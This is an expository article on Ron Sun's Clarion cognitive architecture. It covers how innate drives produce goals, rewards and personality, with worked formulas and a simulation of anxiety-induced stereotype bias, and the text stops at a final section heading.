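# Ron Sun's model of motivation: drives, goals and personality in the Clarion cognitive architecture

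## The Clarion architecture and why Sun gave it motives

Clarion is a computer model of the human mind that Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, has developed since the 1990s. Like other such models, it covers action, memory, reasoning and learning. It also models motivation, which is less common. The program sets its own goals based on a set of largely innate needs, some bodily (food, water) and some social (belonging to a group, excelling at something). Nicholas Wilson, a colleague of Sun's at Rensselaer, co-wrote much of the work on motivation and taught that part of the group's tutorials. The name appears in capitals, CLARION, in older papers.

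Clarion is a cognitive architecture, a single computational framework that covers many mental functions and that researchers reuse across tasks. Most models in psychology are much narrower. A model of how people memorise lists of words, for example, usually doesn't explain how they choose a route home. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, a set of tutorial slides by Sun, Helie and Wilson, compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, which includes the overall design as well as the foundations, walls and roof. In a model of the mind, the counterparts are the main modules, the relations between them, and the basic representations and algorithms inside each. These stay roughly the same across time, tasks and people. Because the architecture has to run as a program, the theorist must also spell out steps that a theory in words can leave vague.

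Sun thinks that a cognitive architecture without motives is missing something basic. John Laird, who develops a rival architecture named Soar, does not mention motives in his definition. In *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), he defines a cognitive architecture as an agent's task-independent memory systems, data representations, processes and interfaces.

### Four subsystems on two levels

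Sun divides Clarion into four subsystems:

- The action-centered subsystem selects actions and learns from their results. It holds procedural knowledge, the kind a person uses to ride a bicycle.
- The non-action-centered subsystem holds facts and memories of past events and reasons with them, usually when the action-centered subsystem directs it to.
- The motivational subsystem holds drives and goals. A drive is an internally felt need that tends to lead to behaviour. A goal is a specific, explicit aim, such as "find food".
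- The metacognitive subsystem sets goals, produces the reward signals from which the agent learns, and adjusts how the other subsystems work, for instance by filtering what reaches them.

Each subsystem has a top level and a bottom level. The top level uses symbols and rules to carry out explicit processes, which a person can be conscious of. The bottom level carries out implicit processes, which are not directly accessible to consciousness, and in the original Clarion it consists of small neural networks. This is a dual-process theory, like the one Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2, though Sun was already building models based on the distinction in 1994.

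A concept at the top level is a node linked to a bundle of small features at the bottom level, so activity can spread in either direction. Learning also works in both directions. When an action the bottom level chose turns out well, the program extracts a rule from it and adds the rule to the top level. It then narrows the rule after failures and tries to widen it after successes. Instructions that start out as explicit rules at the top level gradually turn into habits at the bottom level.

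Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, gives the rough order in which information moves between the subsystems. As an illustration, an office worker who has skipped lunch sees somebody walk past with a sandwich. The sight of the sandwich and the lack of food together activate the food drive, at the bottom level of the motivational subsystem. Other drives are active at the same time, and the worker may also want to impress a manager by finishing a report.

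The metacognitive subsystem now selects a goal based on the active drives and the situation. Suppose hunger prevails and the goal becomes "find food". The action-centered subsystem selects an action based on this goal and what the worker can see. Its bottom level may hold a habit of turning left towards the canteen, while its top level may hold a rule that the canteen shuts at half past two but the shop across the road stays open. Clarion chooses between the two levels at random, with better odds for the level with the better record. If neither level provides a useful action, perhaps because the worker is visiting an unfamiliar office, the action-centered subsystem can call on the non-action-centered subsystem to reason about where food is likely to be.

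The worker then eats. The outside world supplies no reward for this, so the metacognitive subsystem computes one from how well the new state satisfies the active drives. The action-centered subsystem uses that reward to make the successful actions more likely next time. Hunger subsides, and the report can become the goal again. Clarion therefore uses drives both to set the goal at the start of the cycle and to compute the reward at the end.

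### The case for a separate motivational subsystem

A Clarion agent gets goals such as "find food" from its drives, not directly from a programmer. To explain why, Wilson, Helie and Sun, in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, begin with four requirements that any agent has to meet in everyday life. It must attend to essential needs such as hunger, thirst and avoiding danger (sustainability). It must choose its actions by some criterion instead of at random (purposefulness), and they propose choosing actions that help to sustain the agent. It must persist with an activity but be able to give it up when necessary (focus). For example, a worker going to lunch should not turn back for every new email, but should stop eating if a fire alarm sounds. Finally, the agent must be able to learn to do all of this better (adaptivity).

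This list is an incomplete argument for drives, because a program with well-designed goals and priorities could also keep itself supplied, act purposefully and stay focused, at least in situations its designer had foreseen. It could learn as well. The main argument for drives is that somebody or something has to supply the goals. The researcher does this in a laboratory model, but people mostly do it for themselves, and a theory of the mind that takes the goal as given doesn't explain why a person is doing the task at all.

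Sun and colleagues extend the point to theories that replace goals with rewards. They object that saying an agent acts to maximise its rewards or payoffs "leaves open the question of what determines these things". This seems right, and it shows that a complete model needs some account of where goals and rewards come from. The claim that they come from a dozen or more innate drives needs separate support, which Sun takes from older psychological theories of human needs.

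Drives and goals also differ in ways that make it awkward to represent both with one mechanism. Several drives can be active at once, whereas an agent pursues one goal at a time. Drives are also diffuse; hunger, for example, is not a desire for a particular food. They are largely hardwired, while an agent can form and drop goals as circumstances change. Sun therefore places drives at the implicit bottom level and goals at the explicit top level, matching the two-level structure of the rest of Clarion.

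Drives are implicit in the sense that, according to Wilson and colleagues, people cannot access the process that generates a need. A person can notice hunger, or a craving for approval, without being able to observe how it arose or why it is as strong as it is. Goals have to be explicit for more practical reasons. They give the action-centered subsystem something definite to work towards, allow it to put a series of actions in order, and let one part of the system (or one person) communicate a motive to another.

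Sun also treats implicit motives as more basic than explicit ones. On this view, needs that matter for survival came first, and explicit goals arise to clarify and supplement them. Wilson, Sun and Lynch (2012), in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, a later version of the tutorial, add that drives work reflexively and immediately, without complex reasoning. They call the primacy of implicit motives "reasonable to assume" and support it by citing Clark Hull and Abraham Maslow, two twentieth-century theorists of drives and needs. This primacy is a theoretical commitment, and it fits Sun's existing view of action, in which implicit routines are also primary. Not every goal comes directly from an innate need, however. In the same tutorial, the action-centered subsystem can also set goals, and an agent can acquire secondary drives through conditioning or from instructions.

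### Soar, ACT-R and PSI

Sun most often compares Clarion with Soar and with ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. ACT-R's developers mainly want to model human behaviour, while Soar's mainly want to build capable AI agents. The two architectures have similar structures, though. In Laird's comparison, both have a working memory that contains the current situation and the agent's goals, a procedural memory of rule-like knowledge about what to do, and a declarative memory of facts and experiences. On each cycle, the system selects one internal action that fits the contents of working memory. Complex thought comes from long sequences of these cycles, without extra modules for planning, language or metacognition.

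According to Sun and colleagues, neither architecture has a built-in motivational process, and in ACT-R the goals are "externally set and directly hand-coded". This criticism comes from a list of Clarion's advantages that its own developers drew up, though they concede that ACT-R has detailed sensory and motor modules that Clarion lacks. An outside comparison agrees with them about motivation. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which presents a different model, finds no specific connection between goals and intrinsic motivations (motives internal to the agent, including social ones) in architectures that keep the goal in a buffer, as ACT-R does. It contrasts this with Clarion, where such motivations drive the selection of goals.

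Sun says "built-in" because he wants the theory of motivation to belong to the architecture, so that the same drives have to account for behaviour in every task. A modeller could write a Soar rule that creates the goal of finding food whenever a number for hunger passes a threshold, and the resulting agent would look motivated. But the modeller would have supplied the motive for that one agent, and the next modeller would have to start again, perhaps with quite different assumptions.

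Sun's criticism is less fair to Soar on metacognition. In his slides, he says that Soar lacks a "sophisticated" metacognitive process, which is debatable because it depends on what counts as sophisticated. When a Soar agent cannot select or carry out an action, the architecture automatically creates a substate that describes the reason for the impasse, and the agent can reason about its own situation there. The criticism of ACT-R holds up better, since Laird also describes metacognition as relatively unexplored in that architecture.

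Soar and ACT-R have both acquired motivational or emotional extensions, but none has become a standard part of either architecture. In *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion* (2009), Marinier, Laird and Lewis integrated an appraisal theory into Soar. On this theory, emotions result from how a person evaluates a situation. An experimental version of Soar later used such appraisals as an internal source of reward, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes that the current architecture includes no reward of this kind. The extension ACT-R/Φ connects ACT-R's cognitive processes to a model of the body's physiology. *Modeling Task Immersion based on Goal Activation Mechanism* (2024) credits it with showing how body and cognition interact, but not how their relations change over time. The paper also describes other ACT-R models that link arousal to motivation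 and task performance.

The most ambitious attempt involves builders of both Soar and ACT-R. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) would add emotion to the Common Model, an abstract statement of what researchers agree a humanlike mind requires. An emotion module would take in signals from the body, perception and working memory and turn them into a few values, such as pleasantness and arousal, which would then alter how the other modules operate. A companion module would register things like surprise and familiarity. The group twice emailed the attendees of a 2022 workshop on the subject and could not get a consensus even among them. Even if the proposal succeeded, it would not provide what Sun has in mind, because it contains no set of needs and no account of how a need gives rise to a goal. Sun's main criticism of Soar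 and ACT-R therefore still applies to their standard versions, although their developers plainly no longer regard the matter as outside their field.

PSI is a harder case for Sun because it also starts from needs. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner devised the theory, and Joscha Bach developed it into an agent architecture named MicroPsi. In PSI, a deficit inside the agent produces a signal of displeasure. The agent feels an urge, forms goals and learns which actions bring relief, at first by trying things at random. *Artwork creation by a cognitive architecture integrating computational creativity and dual process* (2016) describes MicroPsi as an agent connected to its environment by these urges and by its external senses. The paper presents a digital painter built on MicroPsi, which was chosen because it gives emotion and motivation a role in thinking.

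Sun accepts that PSI resembles Clarion at an abstract level, but judges it less well grounded in psychological evidence and less fully worked out as a set of algorithms, though this is again a competitor's opinion. PSI also derives goals from needs, so Clarion is not unique in doing so. Researchers who build need-driven agents today draw on both traditions. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), for example, cites both Bach's book on PSI and Sun's 2009 paper on drives and goals. If Clarion has an advantage over PSI, it must be in how well its drives account for human behaviour.

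### From the 2003 specification to language models

Sun's 2003 technical specification of Clarion 5.0 already contained equations for the strength of drives. A later addendum, which Wilson and colleagues date to 2007, described the motivational subsystem more fully. Sun (2007) presented the motivational and metacognitive subsystems together in *The Motivational and Metacognitive Control in CLARION*, a chapter in a volume on integrated cognitive models edited by Wayne Gray. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture*, the main journal paper on the subject, appeared in 2009. In it, Sun hypothesized that an agent needs both implicit drives and explicit goals, and had the agent generate its goals "on the fly" as it meets new situations.

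After that, the work turned increasingly to what the drives could explain. Sun's publication list includes two 2014 papers with Wilson on personality, one titled "A model of personality should be a cognitive architecture itself". The book *Anatomy of the Mind*, which sets out version 6.0 of the whole architecture, appeared in 2016. In the 2025 version, Sun keeps the four subsystems and the drives but uses large language models at the bottom level instead of small neural networks, which could not hold nearly as much implicit knowledge as a person has.

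## How drives produce goals, rewards and actions

### The seventeen primary drives

Sun lists seventeen primary drives, which he takes to be largely built-in needs. Lynch (2014), in *Motivation, Microdrives and Microgoals in Mockingbird*, counts six as physiological and eleven as social, matching Sun's division into low-level and high-level drives. The table paraphrases the definitions in Sun's (2018) chapter *Intrinsic Motivation for Truly Autonomous Agents*. The table's last column shows whether each drive makes the agent approach rewards, avoid harm, or both.

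| Drive | Level | The drive to... | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Low | eat | Approach |
| Water | Low | drink | Approach |
| Sleep | Low | rest | Avoidance |
| Reproduction | Low | mate | Approach |
| Avoiding danger | Low | stay out of potentially harmful situations | Avoidance |
| Avoiding unpleasant stimuli | Low | stay away from physical or emotional discomfort | Avoidance |
| Affiliation and belongingness | High | be with others and belong to groups | Both |
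| Dominance and power | High | have power over others | Approach |
| Recognition and achievement | High | excel and appear competent | Approach |
| Autonomy | High | resist control or influence by others | Both |
| Deference | High | willingly follow or serve somebody of higher status | Both |
| Similance | High | identify with others, imitate them and go along with them | Both |
| Fairness | High | treat others fairly and receive fair treatment | Both |
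| Honor | High | follow social norms and codes, and avoid blame | Avoidance |
| Nurturance | High | care for others in need | Approach |
| Conservation | High | preserve, organise or structure things | Avoidance |
| Curiosity | High | explore, discover and learn | Approach |

Similance, deference and honor are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same behaviour. A new employee might wear a suit because everybody else in the office does (similance), because a respected manager likes suits (deference), or because breaking the dress code would bring criticism (honor). Conservation covers behaviour such as tidying a desk or keeping old letters.

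Sun uses the word "drive" more broadly than Clark Hull did. For Hull, a drive was a bodily deficit that behaviour had to reduce. Sun counts any felt need as a drive, whether it is for an activity or an end state, and whether or not behaviour reduces it. Curiosity would hardly fit Hull's definition, since learning something new often makes a person more curious.

Sun's list of high-level drives draws mainly on Henry Murray's long catalogue of human needs, published in 1938, and the sixteen basic desires Steven Reiss proposed in 2004. Sun keeps the items he considers fundamental and treats the rest as combinations or results of them. The conservation drive, for instance, seems to cover Murray's needs for order and retention and Reiss's desires for order and saving. Sun leaves out Murray's needs for aggression and play because he thinks they probably come from more basic drives. He also excludes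 Reiss's desires for eating, romance, exercise and tranquility because they are mostly physiological.

The division of drives into approach and avoidance follows the psychologist Jeffrey Gray, who distinguished a system sensitive to signs of reward from one sensitive to signs of punishment. Sun and colleagues classify a drive by whether satisfying it brings a positive reward of its own. Eating does, but sleep, in their view, mostly ends something bad. Elsewhere in Clarion, strong avoidance drives count as anxiety and change the balance between explicit and implicit control.

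An agent acquires secondary drives while satisfying its primary ones. For example, someone who has repeatedly obtained food and respect by earning money may come, through conditioning, to want money for its own sake. Secondary drives are more changeable than primary drives. Lynch considers secondary drives unlimited in number and knows of no list of them.

Lynch's own examples come from Mockingbird, a program under development in 2014 that was meant to improvise music alongside a live performer. He gave it a drive towards tension and another towards relaxation, each with a threshold. In his illustration, the performer plays quietly and the tension drive rises past its threshold of 0.8, so the agent adopts the goal of raising the tension and plays accordingly. As the music becomes tenser, the tension drive falls and the relaxation drive rises past its threshold of 0.3, so the agent can switch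 to calming the piece down. Lynch expected a low threshold for tension to make the playing more aggressive. The design is a plausible way to steer behaviour from moment to moment, but Lynch wrote these drives by hand, so Mockingbird is not evidence that an agent can acquire them from primary drives.

### How strong a drive is

To compare drives, Clarion needs a number for the strength of each. Sun's basic formula is:

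drive strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive. For the food drive, it is high in a bakery and low in a car park. The deficit is the agent's internal inclination to activate the drive. It may be a current lack, such as an empty stomach, or a lasting sensitivity, such as one person's unusual need for approval. The gain scales the product of the stimulus and the deficit. The baseline is the drive's strength when either of them is zero.

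Sun's group took several requirements for such a formula from Toby Tyrrell's 1993 thesis on how agents should select actions. A drive should strengthen in proportion to the deficit, and the agent should take advantage of opportunities. Multiplying the deficit by the stimulus meets both requirements. If an agent is slightly hungrier than it is thirsty, but there is water nearby and no food, Sun thinks it should drink first. It will, because the low stimulus for food reduces the food drive.

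*Intermediate MS & MCS Setup* (Wilson, 2012), a guide to the Clarion software, includes the output of a sample agent with all gains set to 1 and all baselines to 0. Its autonomy drive has a stimulus of 1 and a deficit of about 0.50, which gives a strength of about 0.50. Its affiliation drive has almost the same deficit but a stimulus of 0, so its strength is 0.

For hunger, a result like that would be dangerous. An agent in an empty room would have no food drive however long it had gone without eating, and would never go and look for food. Sun and colleagues therefore use a variant:

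food drive strength = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

The "max" takes the larger of the two values. With a deficit of 0.8 and no food in sight, the values are 0.24 and 0, so the food drive has a strength of about 0.23. Because the deficit is a factor in both values, the variant is equivalent to setting a minimum of 0.30 on the stimulus for food. A baseline would not have the same effect, because it would stay constant however hungry the agent became.

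They also give formulas for three other drives:

- Avoiding danger: 0.98 × stimulus × sensitivity
- Affiliation and belongingness: 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20
- Recognition and achievement: 0.40 × deficit × stimulus + 0.10

If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the danger drive can reach 0.98 and the food drive 0.95, but affiliation cannot exceed 0.70 or achievement 0.50. The constants therefore amount to a theory of priorities in which bodily needs can outweigh social ones in an emergency, while the social drives always stay slightly active.

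In a finished model, a neural network normally computes the drive strengths. Wilson recommends the formula mainly for testing an agent's configuration. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) proposes using language models for all such implicit processes.

### How the agent chooses a goal

For each possible goal, the metacognitive subsystem multiplies the strength of every drive by that drive's relevance to the goal, and adds up the results:

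goal strength = sum over all drives of (relevance × drive strength)

Relevance measures how well the goal would serve the drive in the current situation. Looking for food serves hunger well, but less well if every shop is shut. In the software, things the agent perceives can also strengthen a goal directly, without acting through a drive. For example, a fire alarm could strengthen the goal of leaving the building.

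Clarion then chooses a goal at random, favouring stronger ones. It uses a Boltzmann distribution, in which a goal's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of (goal strength ÷ temperature). The agent nearly always chooses the strongest goal at a low temperature, while all the goals have similar chances at a high one.

This example uses the published formulas for the food and affiliation drives, but the inputs are invented. An agent is fairly hungry (a food deficit of 0.8) and sees some signs of food nearby (a stimulus of 0.5). Its food drive is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The agent also has an affiliation deficit of 0.6, and some friends are close by (a stimulus of 0.9). Its affiliation drive is 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.20 = 0.47.

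Suppose that "find food" has a relevance of 0.9 to the food drive and 0.1 to affiliation, and that "join the group" has 0.1 and 0.8. The goal strengths are:

- "Find food": 0.9 × 0.38 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.39
- "Join the group": 0.1 × 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 0.41

At a temperature of 0.1, the agent joins the group about 56% of the time. If it skipped another meal and then walked into a kitchen, its food deficit might rise to 1.0 and the food stimulus to 0.9. The food drive would then rise to 0.86 and "find food" to 0.82, while "join the group" would reach only 0.46. At the same temperature, the agent would now look for food about 97% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it would do so only 59% of the time.

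A simpler method is to choose the goal that best serves the strongest drive. Sun and colleagues describe this option but prefer to add up the drives, because addition allows compromises. Suppose the agent in the first situation could also "eat with the group", with a relevance of 0.7 to each drive. This goal scores 0.60, well above the other two, and the agent would choose it about 77% of the time. If only the strongest drive counted, the agent would join the group without eating, because affiliation is its strongest drive and "join the group" serves affiliation slightly better.

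Addition also has a drawback, because a goal that serves many mild needs could beat one that serves an urgent need unless the modeller chooses the relevances carefully. If ten of the seventeen drives each have a strength of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.5, their products add up to 1.0, which is more than "find food" scored when the agent was very hungry.

When two goals are as close as 0.39 and 0.41, repeated random draws would make the agent switch back and forth. Clarion prevents this by giving the current goal a bonus. If the agent in the first situation is already looking for food, a bonus of 0.1 raises its chance of continuing from 44% to 68%. A bonus of this size would still let the agent respond to an emergency. If it had joined the group and then became as hungry as in the second situation, it would switch to finding food about 93% of the time.

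Clarion can also keep several goals on a list. Each goal's activation is highest just after the agent sets the goal, and then decays. The goals on the list compete through another Boltzmann distribution, so recent goals have an advantage, but the agent can return to an older one. The alternative is a goal stack, in which the agent has to remove the newest goal before it can return to the one below. Sun and colleagues consider this too idealised for human behaviour. People who stop writing a report to answer the phone, for example, don't always go straight back to the report.

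Eating lowers the food deficit, which weakens the goal of finding food and lets other goals compete. Sun's group wants the agent to keep eating past minimum satisfaction, since otherwise it might stop after a mouthful. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, by contrast, each goal contains a representation of the desired outcome and ends when the agent achieves that outcome.

### How satisfied drives become rewards

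At the bottom level of the action-centered subsystem, a neural network gives each possible action a Q value, an estimate of the reward that will follow. The agent then draws an action from a Boltzmann distribution, which makes actions with higher Q values more likely. Because the goal is one of the network's inputs, the agent can turn left in a corridor when its goal is food and right in the same corridor when its goal is company.

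The network learns the Q values by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning needs a reward signal, and Wilson and colleagues describe finding a suitable one as the main problem with reinforcement learning. In Clarion, the metacognitive subsystem's reinforcement module produces this signal as a number, based on the agent's perceptions, drives and current goal. The signal can be a simple yes or no, or it can reflect how much the new state satisfies the agent. Either a neural network or a set of explicit rules can compute it.

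The module only has to reward states that directly satisfy a goal, because Q-learning passes the value back to the actions that led there. After each action, the program moves that action's Q value part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted best Q value available in the next state.

For example, suppose all Q values start at 0, the program moves them halfway to the target each time, and the discount is 0.9. An agent walks to a canteen, buys lunch and receives a reward of 1. The value of buying lunch rises to 0.5, while the value of walking to the canteen stays at 0. When the agent makes the same trip the next day, walking leads to a state where it can take an action worth 0.5, so the value of walking rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The agent has begun to learn to walk to the canteen when it is hungry, although it never received a reward for walking.

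Sun's group has given different accounts of what the reward is based on. In the slides by Wilson and colleagues, the module checks how well the new state satisfies the goal, in the context of the active drives. In the 2012 tutorial, it may check the goal, the drives or both. In Sun (2024), the reward depends on how well the active drives are satisfied. The choice can change what an agent learns. Suppose an agent has the goal of finding food and finds only a stale roll in the canteen. It has achieved its goal but is still almost as hungry. It would learn to return to the canteen if the reward were based on the goal, but might not if it were based on the drive.

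In the 2024 version, the agent also stores the reward with its record of each event, and can use it to decide which memories are significant enough to retrieve. Drives influence perception too, because the metacognitive subsystem can use their strengths when it filters the information that reaches other subsystems. The metacognitive subsystem can also change the learning rate or the temperature at which the agent chooses actions.

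### Who sets the numbers, and who chose the drives

Sun criticises ACT-R because its modellers code the goals by hand, but Clarion reduces this hand-coding less than his comparison suggests. In Clarion, the agent selects the goal, but in the software that Wilson describes, the modeller still enters the relevance of each drive to each goal by hand. A modeller who sets the relevance of hunger to "find food" at 1 has written much of the resulting behaviour into the program. Clarion's advantage is that the agent can respond to combinations of needs that the modeller never considered.

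Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating relevance from how well a goal has served a drive in the past, so that the agent could learn relevances from experience. But Wilson notes that the 2012 software had no mechanism to give the metacognitive modules the feedback they would need to learn their own rules, and calls that ability "currently only conceptual".

Gains, deficits and baselines raise a similar problem, because a modeller who can choose them freely could fit many different results. Sun and colleagues offer the constants in their formulas as examples and don't derive them from data. The affiliation drive has a gain of 0.50 and a baseline of 0.20 in their tutorial, but 1 and 0 in Wilson's sample program, which is a software demonstration and doesn't have to be psychologically accurate. Training a neural network to compute the drives doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still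 has to decide what outputs it should learn. A better solution would be to measure a person's settings once and keep them fixed across many tasks. This would suit Sun's theory, in which personality consists largely of lasting differences in these settings.

In the formula for avoiding danger, the earlier slides multiply the stimulus by "certainty", while the 2012 tutorial multiplies it by "sensitivity". The arithmetic is the same, but certainty seems to mean how clear the threat is, and sensitivity how easily the agent is frightened. To estimate the number from an experiment, a modeller would need to know which one to measure.

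The list of drives has some empirical support, mostly indirect. Sun's group cites Reiss for the finding that the primary drives are largely uncorrelated and individually significant, which is a good reason not to merge them into two or three. But Reiss studied his own list of sixteen desires, which only partly matches Sun's seventeen drives. Sun argues that the evidence for Murray's and Reiss's lists carries over to a significant extent because the lists are so similar. This is reasonable for drives that appear on all the lists, such as the need to belong. It is weaker support for Sun's decisions about which needs are basic and which are derived. For example, it isn't obvious why Sun derives play from more basic drives but treats conservation as basic.

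Sun accepts that the evidence fits several similar lists of drives and doesn't single one out. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* notes that Clarion's own account describes its coverage of motivation as rudimentary. Sun proposes choosing between the lists by building models with them and seeing which best reproduces human data. This is difficult because, as Lynch explains, the modeller decides which of the seventeen drives matter in a given simulation. A successful simulation with two or three drives supports those drives but provides little evidence about the others. Comparing whole lists would require running the same tasks with Sun's seventeen drives and with Reiss's sixteen desires, with equal freedom to adjust the parameters in each version.

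## Personality and other human behaviour simulated from drives

People differ in how sociable, careful or anxious they usually are, and these differences can last for decades. But someone who talks to everyone at a party may sit silently in a library the next morning. A theory of personality has to explain both the consistency and the variation. To explain both, Sun and Wilson proposed in their 2014 paper "A model of personality should be a cognitive architecture itself" that personality comes mainly from basic human motives and the processes that turn them into behaviour.

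### How drives produce a personality

In the formula for drive strength, the stimulus depends on the situation, while the gain, the baseline and any lasting part of the deficit belong to the person. Suppose Anna has an affiliation deficit of 0.9 and Ben 0.2. At a party with a stimulus of 0.9, the published formula gives Anna an affiliation drive of about 0.61 and Ben one of 0.29. In a library with a stimulus of 0.1, the values are 0.25 and 0.21. Anna is more sociable in both places, but an observer would hardly notice the difference in the library. Other drives also affect behaviour, so if Ben has a strong need for achievement and the party is full of potential employers, he may talk to more people than Anna does.

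A person with a high baseline is somewhat sociable everywhere, whereas one with a high deficit responds strongly when company is available. Gain and deficit are harder to tell apart because the formula multiplies them, so doubling either has the same effect. A psychologist could separate them only by watching the deficit change, for instance by checking how quickly Anna has had enough of the party. Wilson and colleagues add in their slides that each drive seeks a moderate level of satisfaction, so Ben may need less company than Anna.

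Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These come from factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which characteristics tend to occur together. The traits summarise behaviour without explaining it. In Clarion, each trait would correspond to a group of drives. For example, strong affiliation would look like extraversion, strong curiosity like openness, and strong nurturance like agreeableness. Strong achievement and honor drives would look like conscientiousness. Strong avoidance drives would look like neuroticism, since Clarion treats them as anxiety. Two people could get the same extraversion score for different reasons, one because she likes company and the other because he likes being in charge.

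Sun and Wilson report that their simulations captured the major personality traits and accounted for human data. Other need-based models work similarly. *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* describes how MicroPsi gives each need a weight, a gain from satisfaction, a loss from frustration and a rate at which the need returns. Because gain and loss have separate values, the model can represent a person who enjoys praise only a little but takes criticism very badly. Clarion's basic formula does not separate gain from loss, though a weak recognition drive and a strong honor drive could have much the same effect.

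### Whether personality needs a whole architecture

*The Virtual Personalities Neural Network Model* (Read, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes a rival model that produces the Big Five without a full cognitive architecture. It has one layer for approach motives, such as dominance and affiliation, and another for avoidance motives, such as avoiding rejection. Like Clarion, it multiplies cues from the environment by the person's internal state. The motives in each layer compete, and the winners activate behaviour. Virtual people differ in the sensitivity of the two layers, in the baseline strength of particular motives and in what they have learned, such as whether to expect friendship or rejection at a party.

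Read's team factor-analysed the behaviour of many virtual people and found a structure similar to the Big Five. This is a harder test than matching drives to traits by hand, because the traits have to emerge as a pattern across individuals. However, some of the structure was built in, since the model already included the approach and avoidance systems that Read and colleagues link to extraversion and neuroticism. The same kind of model also reproduced large variations in one person's behaviour over time.

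In *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, the psychologist Marco Del Giudice objects that Read's model and several others have an unsystematic or very restricted account of motivation. He thinks personality research needs a complete motivational architecture, but not a full cognitive one with memory, reasoning and action selection. He wants it to be realistic enough to explain individual differences without too much mechanistic detail, and to cover other animals as well. He calls Clarion sophisticated and says personality theorists have largely overlooked it.

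Del Giudice points out that his own architecture resembles Clarion in one important way. Built-in motivational systems pursue biological ends such as safety and status, often without representing them, while a separate system manages a list of specific goals. But he connects the two through emotions. A threat triggers fear, and fear supplies the goal of getting to safety. He also sees approach and avoidance as tendencies that any motive can produce, not as basic categories of motive. A parent's urge to protect a child, for example, can make the parent move towards the child or away from a fire. This is a problem for Sun's division of the drives into approach and avoidance, and so for his measure of anxiety.

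The best argument for Sun and Wilson's position is that motives affect behaviour only through the rest of the mind. Del Giudice leaves action selection unspecified, so his architecture cannot by itself produce the errors or choices that psychologists measure. His architecture may still be better for comparing species, because researchers could rarely specify the rest of each species' mind. In human experiments, those details can matter a great deal. For example, in the Clarion group's simulation of stereotyping, a social drive changes behaviour only by changing how much people rely on habit.

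### Social anxiety and stereotyping

Wilson, Sun and Mathews (2010), in *A Motivationally Based Computational Interpretation of Social Anxiety Induced Stereotype Bias*, simulated an experiment that Lambert and colleagues published in 2003. The 127 participants had to decide whether a picture showed a gun or a tool. Before each picture, they saw a black or white face for 200 milliseconds. The picture then appeared for 100 milliseconds, and they had 550 milliseconds to respond. After 48 practice trials, Lambert's team told one group that their answers would stay confidential and told the other to expect to discuss theirs with the other people in the room. Each participant then completed 384 trials.

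Participants mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a black face than after seeing a white one. The effect was stronger in the public group, which is surprising because people who expect an audience have more reason to avoid looking prejudiced. The public group also reported more anxiety, averaging 1.89 compared with 1.32 in the other group.

Lambert's team separated two possible causes. Control is how often a person answers based on the object itself. Bias is the chance of answering "gun" when control fails. For trials with a black face, the team estimated them as follows:

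control = share of guns identified correctly − share of tools mistaken for guns

bias = share of tools mistaken for guns ÷ (1 − control)

Across both groups, participants identified 81% of guns correctly after a black face and mistook 24% of tools for guns, which gives a control of 0.57 and a bias of 0.24 ÷ 0.43 = 0.56. Control was lower in the public group than in the private group (0.53 against 0.60), but bias did not differ significantly. The public setting apparently made people less able to override their stereotypes without strengthening the stereotypes themselves.

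Wilson and colleagues treat control in Clarion as the probability of using the top level of the action-centered subsystem, where explicit rules identify an object by its features and ignore the face. The bias is in the neural network at the bottom level, which they trained on 500,000 trials where a black face appeared with a gun about 56% of the time and a white face about half the time.

The honor drive represents social anxiety. Its strength is tanh(0.12x) in the private group and tanh(0.36x) in the public group, where x is the agent's predisposition to anxiety, from 0 to 5. The function tanh rises steeply at first and levels off towards 1. The metacognitive subsystem then converts the drive strength, d, into a probability of using the top level:

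probability of explicit control = −0.38d² + 0.2d + 0.58

This is an inverted-U curve, based on the old idea that a little anxiety can help performance while a lot harms it. The tutorial slides by Wilson and colleagues label the general curve as the probability of using the bottom level. That must be a mistake, because strong anxiety would then make people more controlled, and both the 2010 paper and the slides on this experiment apply the curve to the top level.

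With these numbers, control rises only slightly, from 0.58 without anxiety to a peak of 0.61 at a drive strength of 0.26, and then falls to 0.40 at full strength. An agent with a predisposition of 1 has a control of about 0.60 in both private and public, while an agent with a predisposition of 5 has 0.58 in private but only 0.43 in public. People showed a similar pattern. The public setting clearly reduced control only among participants with above-average anxiety, from 0.60 to 0.51.

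Wilson and colleagues ran 128 agents through the same trials and obtained these results:

| Measure | People | Clarion agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools mistaken for guns, black face | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Tools mistaken for guns, white face | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Guns mistaken for tools, black face | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Guns mistaken for tools, white face | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Control, private group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Control, public group | 0.53 | 0.53 |

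The fit is very close, but much of it follows from arithmetic. If the explicit rules are nearly always right, the agents should mistake a tool for a gun after a black face at a rate of (1 − control) × bias. With the human estimates, this formula gives 0.22 in private and 0.26 in public, and the agents' rates were 0.22 and 0.27. Lambert's team had calculated control and bias from participants' error rates. Wilson and colleagues trained the bias into the network and chose the drive curves with the human control estimates in mind, so the simulation largely reversed that calculation.

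The simulation showed that a drive could produce the effect through a loss of explicit control. This is consistent with Lambert's interpretation but isn't independent evidence for it.

### Hard goals and self-control

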